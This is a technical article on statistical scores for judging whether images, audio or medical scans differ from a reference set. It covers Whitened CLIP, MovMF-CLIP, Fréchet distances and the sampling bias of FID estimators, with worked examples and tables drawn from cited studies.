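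Whitening makes the features uncorrelated, and Betser and colleagues note that uncorrelated features are independent if the distribution is normal. But that assumes the features are jointly normal, which is what needs to be shown. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to multiply every entry of a 768-dimensional standard normal vector by 0.9 or by 1.1. Each entry still looks almost normal and the entries remain uncorrelated, but the vector's norms cluster around 25 and 30, with almost none near the usual 27.7.

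The norm provides a test of the joint distribution. In 768 dimensions, the norms of standard normal vectors have a mean of 27.70 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the typical set is a thin shell. Betser and colleagues report a close match between observation and theory for images, with an observed standard deviation of 3.94 and a theoretical one of 3.96. The theoretical figure can't be right, because it should be about 0.71.

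| | Images | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Observed mean norm | 27.43 | 28.49 |
| Observed standard deviation | 3.94 | 5.72 |
| "Theoretical" standard deviation in the paper | 3.96 | 6.60 |
| Square root of the difference between 768 and the squared observed mean | 3.95 | 6.61 |
| Standard deviation for a standard normal distribution | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The true theoretical value depends only on the number of dimensions, so it must be the same for images and captions. The paper gives the correct formula, √(768 − mean²), where the mean should be the theoretical one. Using the observed means instead gives almost exactly the published figures, as shown in the fourth row of the table. For captions, 768 − mean² is then negative, so the calculation must have dropped the sign.

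The match for images would occur with any distribution, because the comparison tests the observed spread against itself. For any set of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. Whitening fixes the average squared norm at 768, so 768 minus the square of the observed mean norm is the observed variance.

The norms of the images vary about 5.6 times as much as the correct value for a standard normal distribution. Since nearly all the individual features look normal, the extra variation must come mainly from dependence between them. Many features have large values together in some images and small values together in others.

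The mistake doesn't change the ranking, because the log-likelihood always falls as the norm rises, but it does affect any probability the evaluator calculates from the score. A norm of 31.4 is one standard deviation above the observed mean, so if the norms follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, about one image in six lies beyond it. A standard normal distribution would put only about one in five million there, so an evaluator who trusted the formula would treat about a sixth of the ordinary photographs in MS-COCO as almost impossible. Ahnouch and Elaachak's finding that the extreme probabilities are wrong by orders of magnitude is consistent with this calculation.

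### The problem with a single centre

Whitened CLIP measures every image's distance from the same mean, which may lie in a region with no images. The five reference points from the earlier nearest-neighbour example, 0, 1, 2, 10 and 14, have a mean of 5.4 and a variance of 31.04. The last column below gives the density under a mixture of two normal distributions, one fitted to 0, 1 and 2 and the other to 10 and 14.

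| Input | kNN distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Density under the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.40 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 86 | 288 | practically 0 |

Mahalanobis distance ranks 5 as the most ordinary of the four inputs, even though it lies in the gap between the two groups. The mixture, like the kNN distance, rates 5 as much less ordinary than 1.5 and 12. Mahalanobis distance and the mixture both identify 100 as unusual, so a test with only very distant inputs wouldn't reveal the problem.

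Something similar may happen with real photographs. Betser, Hofman and colleagues used Whitened CLIP to score four images of zebras and four of plates of food. Every zebra, including the two generated ones, had a higher likelihood than every plate, even though MS-COCO contains both subjects and plates of food are particularly frequent in it. The researchers suggest that plates of food differ more from each other than zebras do. Eight images can't establish the reason, but they show that a common subject can score as more unusual than a less common one.

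The score also ignores the direction in which an image differs from the mean. The point directly opposite an embedding in the whitened space has the same norm, and so the same score. Betser and colleagues generated images from such opposite points and found that they looked natural but showed something different from the originals. In these images, 6.4% of pixel values were close to pure black or full brightness, compared with 4.2% in the real photographs and 55.5% in images generated from opposite points in unwhitened CLIP space.

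### MovMF-CLIP

*The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, published in July 2026, criticises Whitened CLIP for confusing semantic rarity with abnormality. A valid image of a rare subject may lie far from the overall mean, and a single Gaussian gives it the same low likelihood as a foreign image. The paper's alternative, MovMF-CLIP, allows the reference set to have many centres:

1. Whiten the embeddings as before, so that a few directions with large variance don't dominate the comparison.
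2. Divide each whitened embedding by its length, which leaves a direction u on a sphere.
3. Fit a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions to these directions. Each one is a rounded bump on the sphere, with density C(κ) · exp(κ · mᵀu). Here m is the direction of its centre, κ determines how tightly it is concentrated, and C(κ) makes the total probability equal 1.
4. Score a new image by the logarithm of its total density, adding up the contributions of all the bumps in proportion to their weights.

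To fit the distribution in step 3, the program first works out how likely each image is to belong to each bump. It then moves each bump's centre to the average direction of its images, giving the most weight to the likeliest members, and raises κ if those images lie close together. It repeats both calculations as the fit improves.

Step 2 discards the length of the whitened embedding, which is the only thing Whitened CLIP uses. The two scores therefore depend on different information, so an image that is unusual by one may be ordinary by the other. An evaluator could reasonably compute both.

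The mixture also gives a rough explanation of each score. In one of the paper's examples, the program assigned a photograph of a fruit bowl 64.7% to a bump associated with the words "apples", "fruit" and "food", and 24.4% to another associated with bowls and oranges. When an image scores low, these shares can suggest what it most resembles.

### Rare subjects and foreign images

The paper first used captions to test the criticism that rarity was being confused with abnormality. It divided the MS-COCO captions into those about common concepts (the head) and those about rare concepts (the tail), then measured how well each score separated the two groups. The AUROC was 0.78 for Whitened CLIP and 0.58 for MovMF-CLIP.

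The paper treats a value near 0.5 as ideal because rare but valid captions then don't look unusual, which makes sense for an evaluator who wants to reject foreign inputs. For an evaluator searching for rare but valid examples, the 0.78 is more useful, because a score that rates rare and common concepts almost equally would do little to help her find them.

The image test used MS-COCO as the in-distribution source and OpenImages photographs as the OOD source, after removing categories that appear in both. The table gives results for all MS-COCO images and for only those showing rare concepts. The OOD images are mostly ordinary photographs of other subjects, so this is a test for new classes.

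| Method | FPR95, all | AUROC, all | FPR95, rare | AUROC, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 84.50% | 0.820 | 62.90% | 0.875 |
| EOE | 83.91% | 0.793 | 75.54% | 0.836 |
| NegLabel | 56.48% | 0.856 | 38.77% | 0.914 |
| Whitened CLIP | 67.76% | 0.860 | 75.05% | 0.784 |
| MovMF-CLIP | 48.00% | 0.895 | 33.48% | 0.916 |

Whitened CLIP is the only method that does worse on the rare concepts than on the full set, which supports the paper's criticism. Its threshold for keeping 95% of the rare images also accepts three quarters of the foreign ones. MovMF-CLIP accepts a third of the foreign images in the rare-concept test, but nearly half on the full set.

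The other four methods all do better on the rare images than on the full set. If a method treated rare and common images alike, its two results should be about the same. MCM improves too, although it has no distribution fitted to images, so part of the explanation may be that the rare images show objects that are easy to name. NegLabel comes within 0.002 of MovMF-CLIP's AUROC on the rare images without using reference photographs, but it needs the class names.

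The paper repeated the comparison with two other vision-language models, BLIP-2 and CoCa. MovMF-CLIP had the lower FPR95 each time:

| Encoder | Whitening only, all | Mixture, all | Whitening only, rare | Mixture, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.76% | 48.00% | 75.05% | 33.48% |
| BLIP-2 | 32.02% | 25.32% | 46.65% | 45.57% |
| CoCa | 86.23% | 66.14% | 92.12% | 80.02% |

The mixture's large advantage on rare images with CLIP almost disappears with BLIP-2. With both of the other encoders, the mixture does worse on rare images than on the full set, so it doesn't solve the problem in general. On the full set, changing the encoder from CLIP to BLIP-2 improves on the simple whitened score more than replacing that score with a mixture does.

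### Testing on the images used for fitting

All these figures for the fitted scores may be too favourable. The paper reports using the MS-COCO validation images both to estimate the densities and to evaluate them, and it mentions no separate in-distribution test images. The fitted scores therefore appear to have been tested on the same images used to fit the distributions, while the OpenImages photographs were new. This overlap would give them an advantage that MCM, EOE and NegLabel didn't have.

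A mixture with many components can fit its reference images especially closely. The paper used 500 components to describe the content of images and says that its settings were the same for all tasks. With 5,000 images, each component would have ten on average. In the extreme case where the embeddings point in unrelated directions in 768 dimensions, the ten in a component are nearly at right angles to each other, but each has a cosine of about 0.32 with their average. A new, unrelated embedding has a cosine of about 0 with a typical component's centre, and only about 0.1 with the closest of the 500. The paper's formula for κ gives about 270 for such a component, so the gap in cosine becomes a difference of more than 50 in the log-density. The score would then separate the images used to fit the mixture from new ones, even if both came from the same source.

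Real photographs form groups, so a component fitted to pictures of surfers should also fit a new one, and the true bias is probably much smaller. But without results on unused MS-COCO images, we can't tell how much of the improvement from 67.76% to 48.00% would remain. An evaluator can check her own fit by fitting the distribution to half of the reference images and computing the AUROC between the two halves, which should be close to 0.5. If the unused half scores as clearly more unusual, she should try fewer components or collect more reference images.

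## Measuring a set of inputs with a Fréchet distance

Whitened CLIP summarises the reference set with a mean and a covariance matrix, then measures how far one image lies from that mean. A Fréchet distance measures how much the reference set's mean and covariance differ from those of a new batch. Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced FID, the version that uses Inception, in 2017 to judge image generators.

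### The mean term and the covariance term

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, write the formula as

FD = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A) + Tr(B) − 2 Tr((A^½ B A^½)^½).

Here μ and A are the mean and covariance of the reference embeddings, and ν and B are those of the new batch. Tr, the trace, sums a matrix's diagonal, so Tr(A) is the total variance over all dimensions. A^½ is the matrix that gives A when multiplied by itself.

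The first term, ‖μ − ν‖², is the squared distance between the two centres. The rest, the covariance term, is the squared Bures–Wasserstein distance between the two covariances. It is zero if the covariances are equal, and otherwise positive. Some papers report the square root of the whole expression, so an evaluator should check which version each figure uses before comparing them.

With a single feature, the covariances are just the variances σ² and τ², and the formula simplifies to

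FD = (μ − ν)² + (σ − τ)².

Suppose the feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 in the reference set, and a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1 in the batch. The squared difference in means and the squared difference in standard deviations are both 4, so the distance is 8. Half of it comes from the batch's higher average and half from its lower variety. A batch with the reference set's variety and a mean of about 12.8 would also have a distance of 8, so the two terms are worth printing separately.

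With several uncorrelated features, the distance is the sum of these one-dimensional distances. A change in the correlation between features also increases the distance. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 in both sets, but are uncorrelated in the reference set and have a correlation of 0.8 in the batch. The distance is then 0.42, even though neither feature has changed individually.

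The features with the largest spread influence the distance most. A 10% increase in standard deviation adds 1 to the distance for a feature whose standard deviation was 10, but only 0.01 for one whose standard deviation was 1.

### Different sets with a distance of zero

The formula comes from the problem of moving one distribution onto another. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible average of the squared distances that the points move. For two Gaussians in one dimension, this average is smallest when each point stays the same number of standard deviations from the mean. A point z standard deviations above the old mean then moves from μ + σz to ν + τz. Since z averages 0 and z² averages 1, the average squared move is (μ − ν)² + (σ − τ)², the same as above.

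Chen and colleagues state that the Fréchet formula is exactly the squared 2-Wasserstein distance when both distributions are Gaussian. For other distributions, researchers usually replace each one with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. The result never exceeds the true squared 2-Wasserstein distance, but it can be far below it.

The following two sets show how this can happen:

| Set | Values | Mean | Variance |
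|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Batch | −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 1 |

Their Fréchet distance is zero because the means and variances match. But no value in the batch occurs in the reference set, and the optimal way to turn one set into the other moves every point by 1, so the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is 1. If −1 stood for cats and 1 for dogs, most of the batch would be animals halfway between the two. A nearest-neighbour score would detect the mismatch, since every batch value is 1 away from its nearest reference value, while every reference value has exact copies at distance 0.

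Real embeddings aren't Gaussian either. In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) projected the embeddings of each image collection onto 1,000 random directions and tested each projection for normality. The table gives the average p-values.

| Images | CLIP | Inception |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | 0.016 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹² |
| Dogs | 0.19 | 1 × 10⁻³¹ |
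| Celebrity faces | 0.067 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| ImageNet | 0.093 | 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |

CLIP does much better than Inception, but this doesn't make its embeddings Gaussian. For Gaussian data, the p-values would average about 0.5. The test is also lenient, since embeddings can look Gaussian along single directions without being jointly Gaussian.

The same researchers checked how well FID tracks KL divergence, a more direct measure of the difference between two distributions. They sampled 100,000 small images from Image-GPT, a model that gives an exact probability for every image it generates. They trained other models on these images and estimated each one's KL divergence from Image-GPT. The rank correlation between FID and KL divergence (Kendall's τ) was 0.70, so the two measures ranked about 85% of model pairs in the same order. FID also fluctuated during training when KL divergence was barely changing.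 Some of this disagreement may come from Inception's features or sampling error rather than from reducing each set to a mean and covariance. Whatever the cause, a small difference in FID is weak evidence that one set is closer to the reference than another.

### A poor score for a single input

A single embedding x has a mean of x and no spread, so its covariance is zero. The last part of the formula disappears, leaving

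FD = ‖x − μ‖² + Tr(Σ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the reference set. Tr(Σ) is the same for every input, so this score ranks inputs by their plain distance from the mean. For embeddings of length 1, this is the same ranking as conformity gives, and it has the same weakness of treating all directions alike.

Suppose the reference set has a mean of zero and two uncorrelated features with variances of 100 and 1, so Tr(Σ) is 101.

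| Input | Fréchet distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 101 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | 201 | 1 |
| (0, 5) | 126 | 25 |

The point (10, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean and (0, 5) is five, so the Mahalanobis distance is correctly larger for (0, 5). The Fréchet distance is larger for (10, 0), even though that point is less unusual.

The values are also misleading. An input exactly at the centre of the reference set has a Fréchet distance of 101 from the set, and the reference inputs average 202 when measured individually, even though the whole set has a distance of zero from itself.

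The constant Tr(Σ) is useful when the evaluator is judging a batch. If a generator has collapsed to near-copies of one face, their embeddings have almost no covariance, so the batch's distance is at least about Tr(Σ), even if the face is ordinary.

The evaluator can score a single image by its Mahalanobis distance, using the same mean and covariance. Betzalel and colleagues did the equivalent with images of wild animals, fitting a Gaussian to 20,000 real images and ranking 10,000 generated ones by their density under it. Many of the lowest-ranked images looked like anomalies when they used CLIP embeddings, but most looked like valid pictures of animals when they used Inception. They inspected only a small number of images, though they saw similar behaviour with other generators and image collections.

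### A few outliers in a large batch

Suppose a batch of 10,000 images comes from the same source as the reference set, except that 100 of them (1%) are shifted by 10 standard deviations along one axis. In units of that standard deviation, the batch mean rises by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the distance. The variance along the axis rises from 1 to 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 1.99, so the standard deviation rises to 1.41. The covariance term is then about 0.41² = 0.17, which brings the total distance to only about 0.18.

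| Share of the batch that moved | Mean term | Covariance term | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 1 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Moving the entire batch by 0.42 standard deviations would also give a distance of 0.18. An evaluator can't tell from the distance alone whether a hundred images are extreme or all 10,000 have shifted slightly. She may not notice either problem, because the error from estimating large covariance matrices can be much greater than 0.18.

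She could split the batch into smaller groups by source, date or camera and compute a distance for each. If all 100 outliers came from one camera that took 1,000 of the pictures, they would make up 10% of that camera's group, and the distance would be 5.7 instead of 0.18. But if the outliers are scattered at random, splitting the batch doesn't help, and she needs a score for each image.

### Grading test sets in CLIP space

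The Fréchet distance is more naturally used to measure whole collections of inputs. OOD detectors can do well on one test set and badly on another, so it helps to know how far each test set is from the ordinary data. To measure this, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) scored entire datasets rather than individual images in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*.

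They embedded each dataset with CLIP, scaled the embeddings to length 1, and measured its distance from the detector's ordinary dataset in four ways. Two were the Fréchet distance and KID, a kernel-based alternative. The others were the average distance from an image to the nearest class centre and to the nearest class description. A clustering program then used all four to sort the datasets into near, mid and far groups. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary dataset, some of the results were:

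| Dataset | Fréchet distance | Distance to nearest class centre | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.003 | 0.63 | – |
| CIFAR-100 (similar objects) | 0.16 | 0.81 | near |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 0.32 | 0.93 | near |
| iSUN (scenes) | 0.49 | 0.84 | mid |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.64 | 1.15 | far |
| Textures | 0.67 | 1.06 | far |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.70 | 0.86 | mid |

For embeddings of length 1, the Fréchet distance can't exceed 4, which is one reason these figures are much smaller than typical FIDs. CIFAR-10's own test images give a baseline of 0.003. The house numbers that pixel-based models rated as more ordinary than CIFAR-10 photographs are the furthest dataset by this measure.

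Even so, the clustering put SVHN in the middle group, because its images were closer to CIFAR-10's class centres than the images in Places365 and Textures were. The clustering and the Fréchet distance also disagreed when TinyImageNet was the ordinary dataset. Places365 had a smaller Fréchet distance than a cropped version of LSUN (0.39 and 0.50), but the clustering put Places365 in the middle group and LSUN in the near group.

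The order of the datasets by Fréchet distance was fairly stable across three sizes of CLIP, with rank correlations averaging 0.92 and a minimum of 0.83. This stability doesn't prove that the order matches how hard the datasets are for a detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that a classifier relying on texture or background may misclassify images with high confidence even when CLIP places them far away. They also note that CLIP-type models represent the type of an industrial part better than its defects, so a set of scratched parts might lie close to a set of clean ones.

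### Predicting how much a classifier's accuracy will fall

In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) tested whether the distance can predict a classifier's accuracy on images without labels. Their unit was again a set. They used a classifier of handwritten digits trained on MNIST and a classifier of photographs in 12 classes trained on MS-COCO, and followed these steps:

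1. Take labelled images from the same source as the training data, and make many altered copies of the whole set. Each copy has new backgrounds and a random combination of three changes, such as rotation, colour or sharpness. There were 3,000 altered sets of digits and 1,600 of photographs.
2. Embed every set with the classifier's own features, and compute its Fréchet distance from the training set.
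3. Use the labels to measure the classifier's accuracy on each altered set.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts accuracy from distance.
5. Apply the line to real datasets without using their labels.

Across the altered sets, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both digits and photographs. The accuracy predictions were less reliable on real datasets. The table also includes a small neural network that predicts accuracy from the distance, the mean and a condensed version of the covariance.

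| Real dataset | Actual accuracy | Predicted from the distance | Predicted by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

The straight line's root mean square error was 9.9 percentage points for digits and 8.6 for photographs. Among the photograph datasets, Caltech had the largest error. Its pictures show prominent objects on simple backgrounds, so they are very different from MS-COCO but easy to classify. A large distance shows that a dataset differs from the training set, which does not always make it harder to classify.

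The network did better, with errors of 1.5 and 3.0 points, probably because it could learn which kinds of difference matter. Deng and Zheng also tried counting the images on which the classifier was more than 70% confident. The error was 1.5 points for photographs, lower than for either method in the table, but 18.1 points for digits. The result also depended on the confidence threshold, which is hard to choose without labels.

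The altered sets are probably an easier test than real ones. *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021), which includes the Fréchet distance among its baselines, found that accuracy was consistently easier to predict on synthetic test sets. Prediction errors were as low as 1.28 points on artificially corrupted CIFAR images, but always above 7 points on a real-world test set. An evaluator shouldn't expect the correlation of −0.91 to hold for photographs from a new camera or country.

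### Scoring one song

The Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) applies the same formula to embeddings of sound. It usually compares all of a music generator's output with a reference set. But an audio encoder splits a recording into short windows and produces an embedding for each, so the formula can treat a single song as a set with its own mean and covariance. *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* (Gui, Gamper and colleagues, 2023) uses this to score each song separately.

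The researchers scored the clips in MusicCaps, a collection of ten-second extracts from online videos with descriptions by experts. GPT-4 read the descriptions and labelled the recording quality and musical quality of each clip. They predicted that the 5% of clips with the highest distances (276 clips) were bad recordings and that the 5% with the lowest distances were good music. Encoders trained on both audio and text, such as CLAP, gave the best predictions overall. VGGish, the usual choice for FAD, was only slightly better than chance at predicting musical quality.

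The most distant clips depended heavily on the encoder:

- With EnCodec, an audio compression model, they had heavy distortion or clipping.
- With one version of CLAP, they included field recordings, a clip of speech and simple synthesizer sounds.
- With MERT, a self-supervised music model, they were synthetic tones that hardly changed.
- With VGGish and MusicCaps itself as the reference set, four of the top five were bagpipe music.

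Bagpipes are a good example of semantic rarity, because the recording itself may have nothing wrong with it. Gui and colleagues note that bagpipes were also the easiest of 527 sounds for one family of audio classifiers to recognise, and they suggest that very recognisable sounds may have unusual embeddings. At the other end of the ranking, the five closest clips were all pop or rock when the reference set was mostly pop and rock, but they included jazz and Latin music when the reference set was more varied.

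In a listening test, ten participants rated 300 ten-second excerpts, 150 from three music generators and 150 from existing recordings. The per-song distance again agreed best with people's ratings when it used CLAP-type encoders, and poorly when it used VGGish. All ten participants worked at Microsoft, so the test is weak evidence about listeners in general.

Per-song FAD avoids some of the problems of scoring a single image, but a short clip gives few embeddings. VGGish divides ten seconds into about ten windows, so the clip's covariance can describe variation along at most nine independent directions in the 128-dimensional embedding space. One version of CLAP starts a new ten-second window every second, so a ten-second clip contains only one full window. Unless the software adds silence or repeats the sound to create more windows, the score is then the single-input formula, ‖x − μ‖² + Tr(Σ).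 Whole songs give a better estimate of the covariance because they contain more windows.

### Medical scans

*Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (Konz, Osuala and colleagues, 2024) adapted the distance to medical images. FRD uses 464 predefined measurements of brightness and texture, called radiomic features, instead of a trained encoder. Some of these features come from the original scan and others from filtered versions that isolate coarse or fine detail. An earlier alternative, RadFID, uses the features of a network trained on medical images (RadImageNet).

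FRD compares two sets of scans. To detect single OOD scans, Konz and colleagues used a simpler score, the distance between a scan's features and the average features of the reference set. This score ranks scans in the same order as the single-input Fréchet formula. For FRD, they divide each feature by its standard deviation in the reference set. If they did the same for this score, it would solve part of the earlier problem, because (10, 0) would become (1, 0) and rank below (0, 5). But the score would still ignore correlations between features.

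They tested four shifts. The breast scans came from two manufacturers' scanners, the brain scans from two MRI settings, and the spine and abdomen scans from MRI and CT. The table gives AUROCs for single scans.

| Features | Breast | Brain | Spine | Abdomen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, as in FID | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| RadImageNet, as in RadFID | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
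| 94 radiomic features (first version) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 464 radiomic features (FRD) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The difference between scanner manufacturers was hard to see by eye, and both trained networks did worse than chance at detecting it. The 464 features separated the two manufacturers perfectly. Konz and colleagues think this is because the filtered versions capture subtle detail. But on the brain scans, ordinary ImageNet features did better.

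Konz and colleagues also report the percentage of OOD scans detected with FRD's features at a fixed threshold, which averages 92%. One of the four figures behind this average must be wrong. For brain scans, they report that the score detected 95% of OOD scans, correctly accepted 92% of ordinary ones, and had an overall accuracy of 57%, but overall accuracy has to lie between the other two figures. The other results imply that the two groups were about equal in size, so if the 57% accuracy and the 92% acceptance rate are correct, the score detected only about 22% of the OOD brain scans. That detection rate would also fit the AUROC of 0.76, and it would lower the average from 92% to about 73%.

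The same single-scan score can help find disease. It distinguished unhealthy from healthy breast scans with an AUROC of 0.950 when the reference set contained healthy scans. When the researchers added a second reference set of scans with cancer and assigned each new scan to the set whose average was closer, the AUROC rose to 0.989.

Konz and colleagues also used FRD to compare sets of images, as it was designed to do. Three specialists rated the realism of 90 synthetic mammograms in six groups of 15. Groups with a lower FRD from real mammograms tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of about −0.65, but with only six groups, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance. For a hospital that receives a dataset from another site, Konz and colleagues propose a score that estimates the probability that the dataset as a whole is OOD. The score was close to 1 for three of their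 four OOD datasets, a result they describe as preliminary.

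## How many samples each score needs

Researchers usually compute FID from 50,000 images, but a hospital may have only a few hundred scans to compare. The number matters because the Fréchet formula uses the true mean and covariance of each distribution, which an evaluator can only estimate from samples. The usual plug-in estimate puts the sample means and covariances straight into the formula. The result is too high on average, by an amount that depends on the number of images, the encoder and the images themselves.

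### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

Suppose the reference embeddings follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and the evaluator knows its mean and covariance exactly. Her batch of n embeddings comes from the same distribution, so the true distance is 0. The plug-in estimate can't be negative, so any sampling error pushes it above 0. The size of the error follows in three steps:

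1. Each of the d sample means has a variance of 1/n, so the squared distance between the centres averages d/n.
2. The sample covariance is the identity matrix plus an error matrix H. The d entries on H's diagonal have a variance of about 2/n, and the other d² − d entries have a variance of about 1/n. The squares of all the entries therefore add up to about (d² + d)/n on average.
3. A feature with an estimated variance of 1 + h adds (√(1 + h) − 1)² to the distance, which is about h²/4 when h is small. With many features, the covariance term is about a quarter of the sum from step 2.

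Together these give

bias ≈ (d² + d)/4n + d/n.

Inception describes each image with 2,048 numbers. With 50,000 images, the bias in the Fréchet distance is about 21, and nearly all of it comes from the covariance. With 10,000 images, the bias is about 105. If the reference statistics also come from a sample of 50,000 images, the bias of 21 roughly doubles.

Real features have smaller and unequal variances, which reduces the bias. When the two sets have the same distribution, a formula from Chen and colleagues implies that each pair of uncorrelated directions with variances a and b adds about ab/((a + b)n) to the bias. A pair with variances of 1 and 1 adds 0.5/n, but a pair with variances of 1 and 0.01 adds only about 0.01/n. In their tests on ImageNet generators, the plug-in estimate from 50,000 Inception embeddings was off by about 0.63, compared with the 21 expected for uncorrelated features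 with a variance of 1.

The error is much larger for small batches. A covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 images has zero variance in at least 1,049 of Inception's 2,048 directions. In the standard normal example, each of these directions adds 1 to the distance. An evaluator who splits a batch by camera to look for outliers should therefore compare groups of equal size, because otherwise the camera with the fewest images may appear the most unusual.

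### A wrong ranking from 50,000 samples

The bias can differ between models, which can distort their rankings. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) constructs an example using 2,048-dimensional normal vectors with the negative values set to zero. These resemble Inception's features more closely than plain normal vectors do. The paper compares two artificial models with a reference distribution whose mean and covariance can be calculated exactly.

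| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True distance | 1123.0 | 1114.8 |
| Average estimate from 50,000 samples | 1133.7 | 1136.2 |
| Average estimate from 100,000 samples | 1128.0 | 1126.4 |

Model 2 is closer to the reference, but with 50,000 samples Model 1 had the lower estimated Fréchet distance in all 100 trials. Repeating the measurement would not have revealed the mistake, because the estimates had standard deviations of only 0.2 and 0.5. With 100,000 samples, the estimates ranked the models correctly every time.

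Even with a single feature, an imperfect model can get a lower average estimated Fréchet distance than a perfect one. Suppose the reference is a standard normal distribution and each model supplies 100 samples. A perfect model's estimated distance averages about 0.0150. A model with a standard deviation of 0.99 averages slightly less, about 0.0149, because a narrower distribution produces smaller sampling errors.

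Bińkowski and colleagues also proved that no estimator of the distance can be unbiased for all distributions. Suppose a model's output is a mixture of two normal distributions with mean 0, where a share α has a standard deviation of 1 and the rest has a standard deviation of 2. The variance of the mixture is 4 − 3α, so its true distance from a standard normal reference is (√(4 − 3α) − 1)². Each sample comes from the first distribution with probability α and from the second with probability 1 − α, so the average value of any estimator that uses n samples is a polynomial in α. The true distance is not a polynomial in α, because it contains √(4 − 3α), so the two can't be equal for every α.

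The proof relies on mixtures, so an unbiased estimator may still exist for purely normal distributions, as Bińkowski and colleagues point out. The proof also doesn't rule out an estimator whose bias is too small to matter.

### Extrapolating to an infinite sample

*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) uses the fact that the bias is nearly proportional to 1/n. Estimates plotted against 1/n fall close to a straight line, and the line's value at 1/n = 0, called FID∞, is the estimate for an infinite sample.

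Suppose the plug-in estimate is 12 with 10,000 images and 10 with 20,000. Doubling the sample halves the bias, so the drop of 2 means the remaining bias is also 2 and FID∞ is 8. Chong and Forsyth use 15 points instead of two. They compute the FID for random selections of different sizes from a pool of 50,000 generated images and fit a line by regression.

The method would have worked on the two artificial models. Doubling the estimate from 100,000 samples and subtracting the estimate from 50,000 gives 1122.3 for Model 1 and 1116.6 for Model 2. These values rank the models correctly, and each is within 2 of the true distance.

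Extrapolation also magnifies random errors. If the estimate from 20,000 images had been 10.2 instead of 10, FID∞ would have been 8.4. Chong and Forsyth reduce the noise by giving the generator evenly spaced random inputs (a Sobol sequence) instead of independent ones, which lowered the standard deviation of one generator's FID from 0.058 to 0.044. This requires control of the generator's inputs, so it doesn't help with a batch of photographs.

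Chong and Forsyth conclude that no comparison of plug-in FIDs is reliable, even with equal numbers of images. In their example, two separately trained networks with the same design swap ranks as n grows. The slopes of Chong and Forsyth's lines also differ widely between generators, but most of those generators produced different kinds of images, so nobody would have ranked them against each other.

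The newer ImageNet tests suggest a milder conclusion because the error of the plug-in estimate varied little between generators. At 50,000 images, the error averaged 0.629 across the seven generators that Chen and colleagues tested, with a standard deviation of 0.027. Bias is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 0.5 between two such generators, though it could explain a gap of 0.03. Bias may differ more between batches that differ more in variety.

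### Two estimators from 2026

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published two further corrections.

VALE (variance-aware linear extrapolation) extends FID∞. The bias also has smaller parts proportional to 1/n², 1/n³ and so on, and VALE takes a weighted combination of estimates from several sample sizes so that the first few parts cancel (the first two in VALE₂). Estimates from small subsets are noisier, so VALE accounts for their variance when it sets the weights.

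RTD (relative Taylor debiasing) reduces bias by multiplying averages from separate batches. Squaring one batch's average overestimates the square of the true mean on average, because the batch's random error is squared too. Multiplying the averages of two separate batches avoids this bias because their errors are independent and average out. RTD uses part of the sample to get a rough covariance, then writes the remaining correction as a series of such products and estimates each one from separate batches.

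Chen and colleagues derived how the error depends on d and n for normally distributed embeddings and a known reference distribution. The table leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the number of images needed grows but not what that number is.

| Estimator | Error with n samples | Samples needed for the same error when d doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | √(d/n) + d²/n | 4 times as many |
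| FID∞ | √(d/n) + d³/n² | 2.8 times |
| VALE₂ | √(d/n) + d⁴/n³ | 2.5 times |
| RTD | √(d/n) | 2 times |

The first term is random error and the second is bias. Chen and colleagues also proved that no method can do better than √(d/n) in general, so RTD is optimal up to a constant factor.

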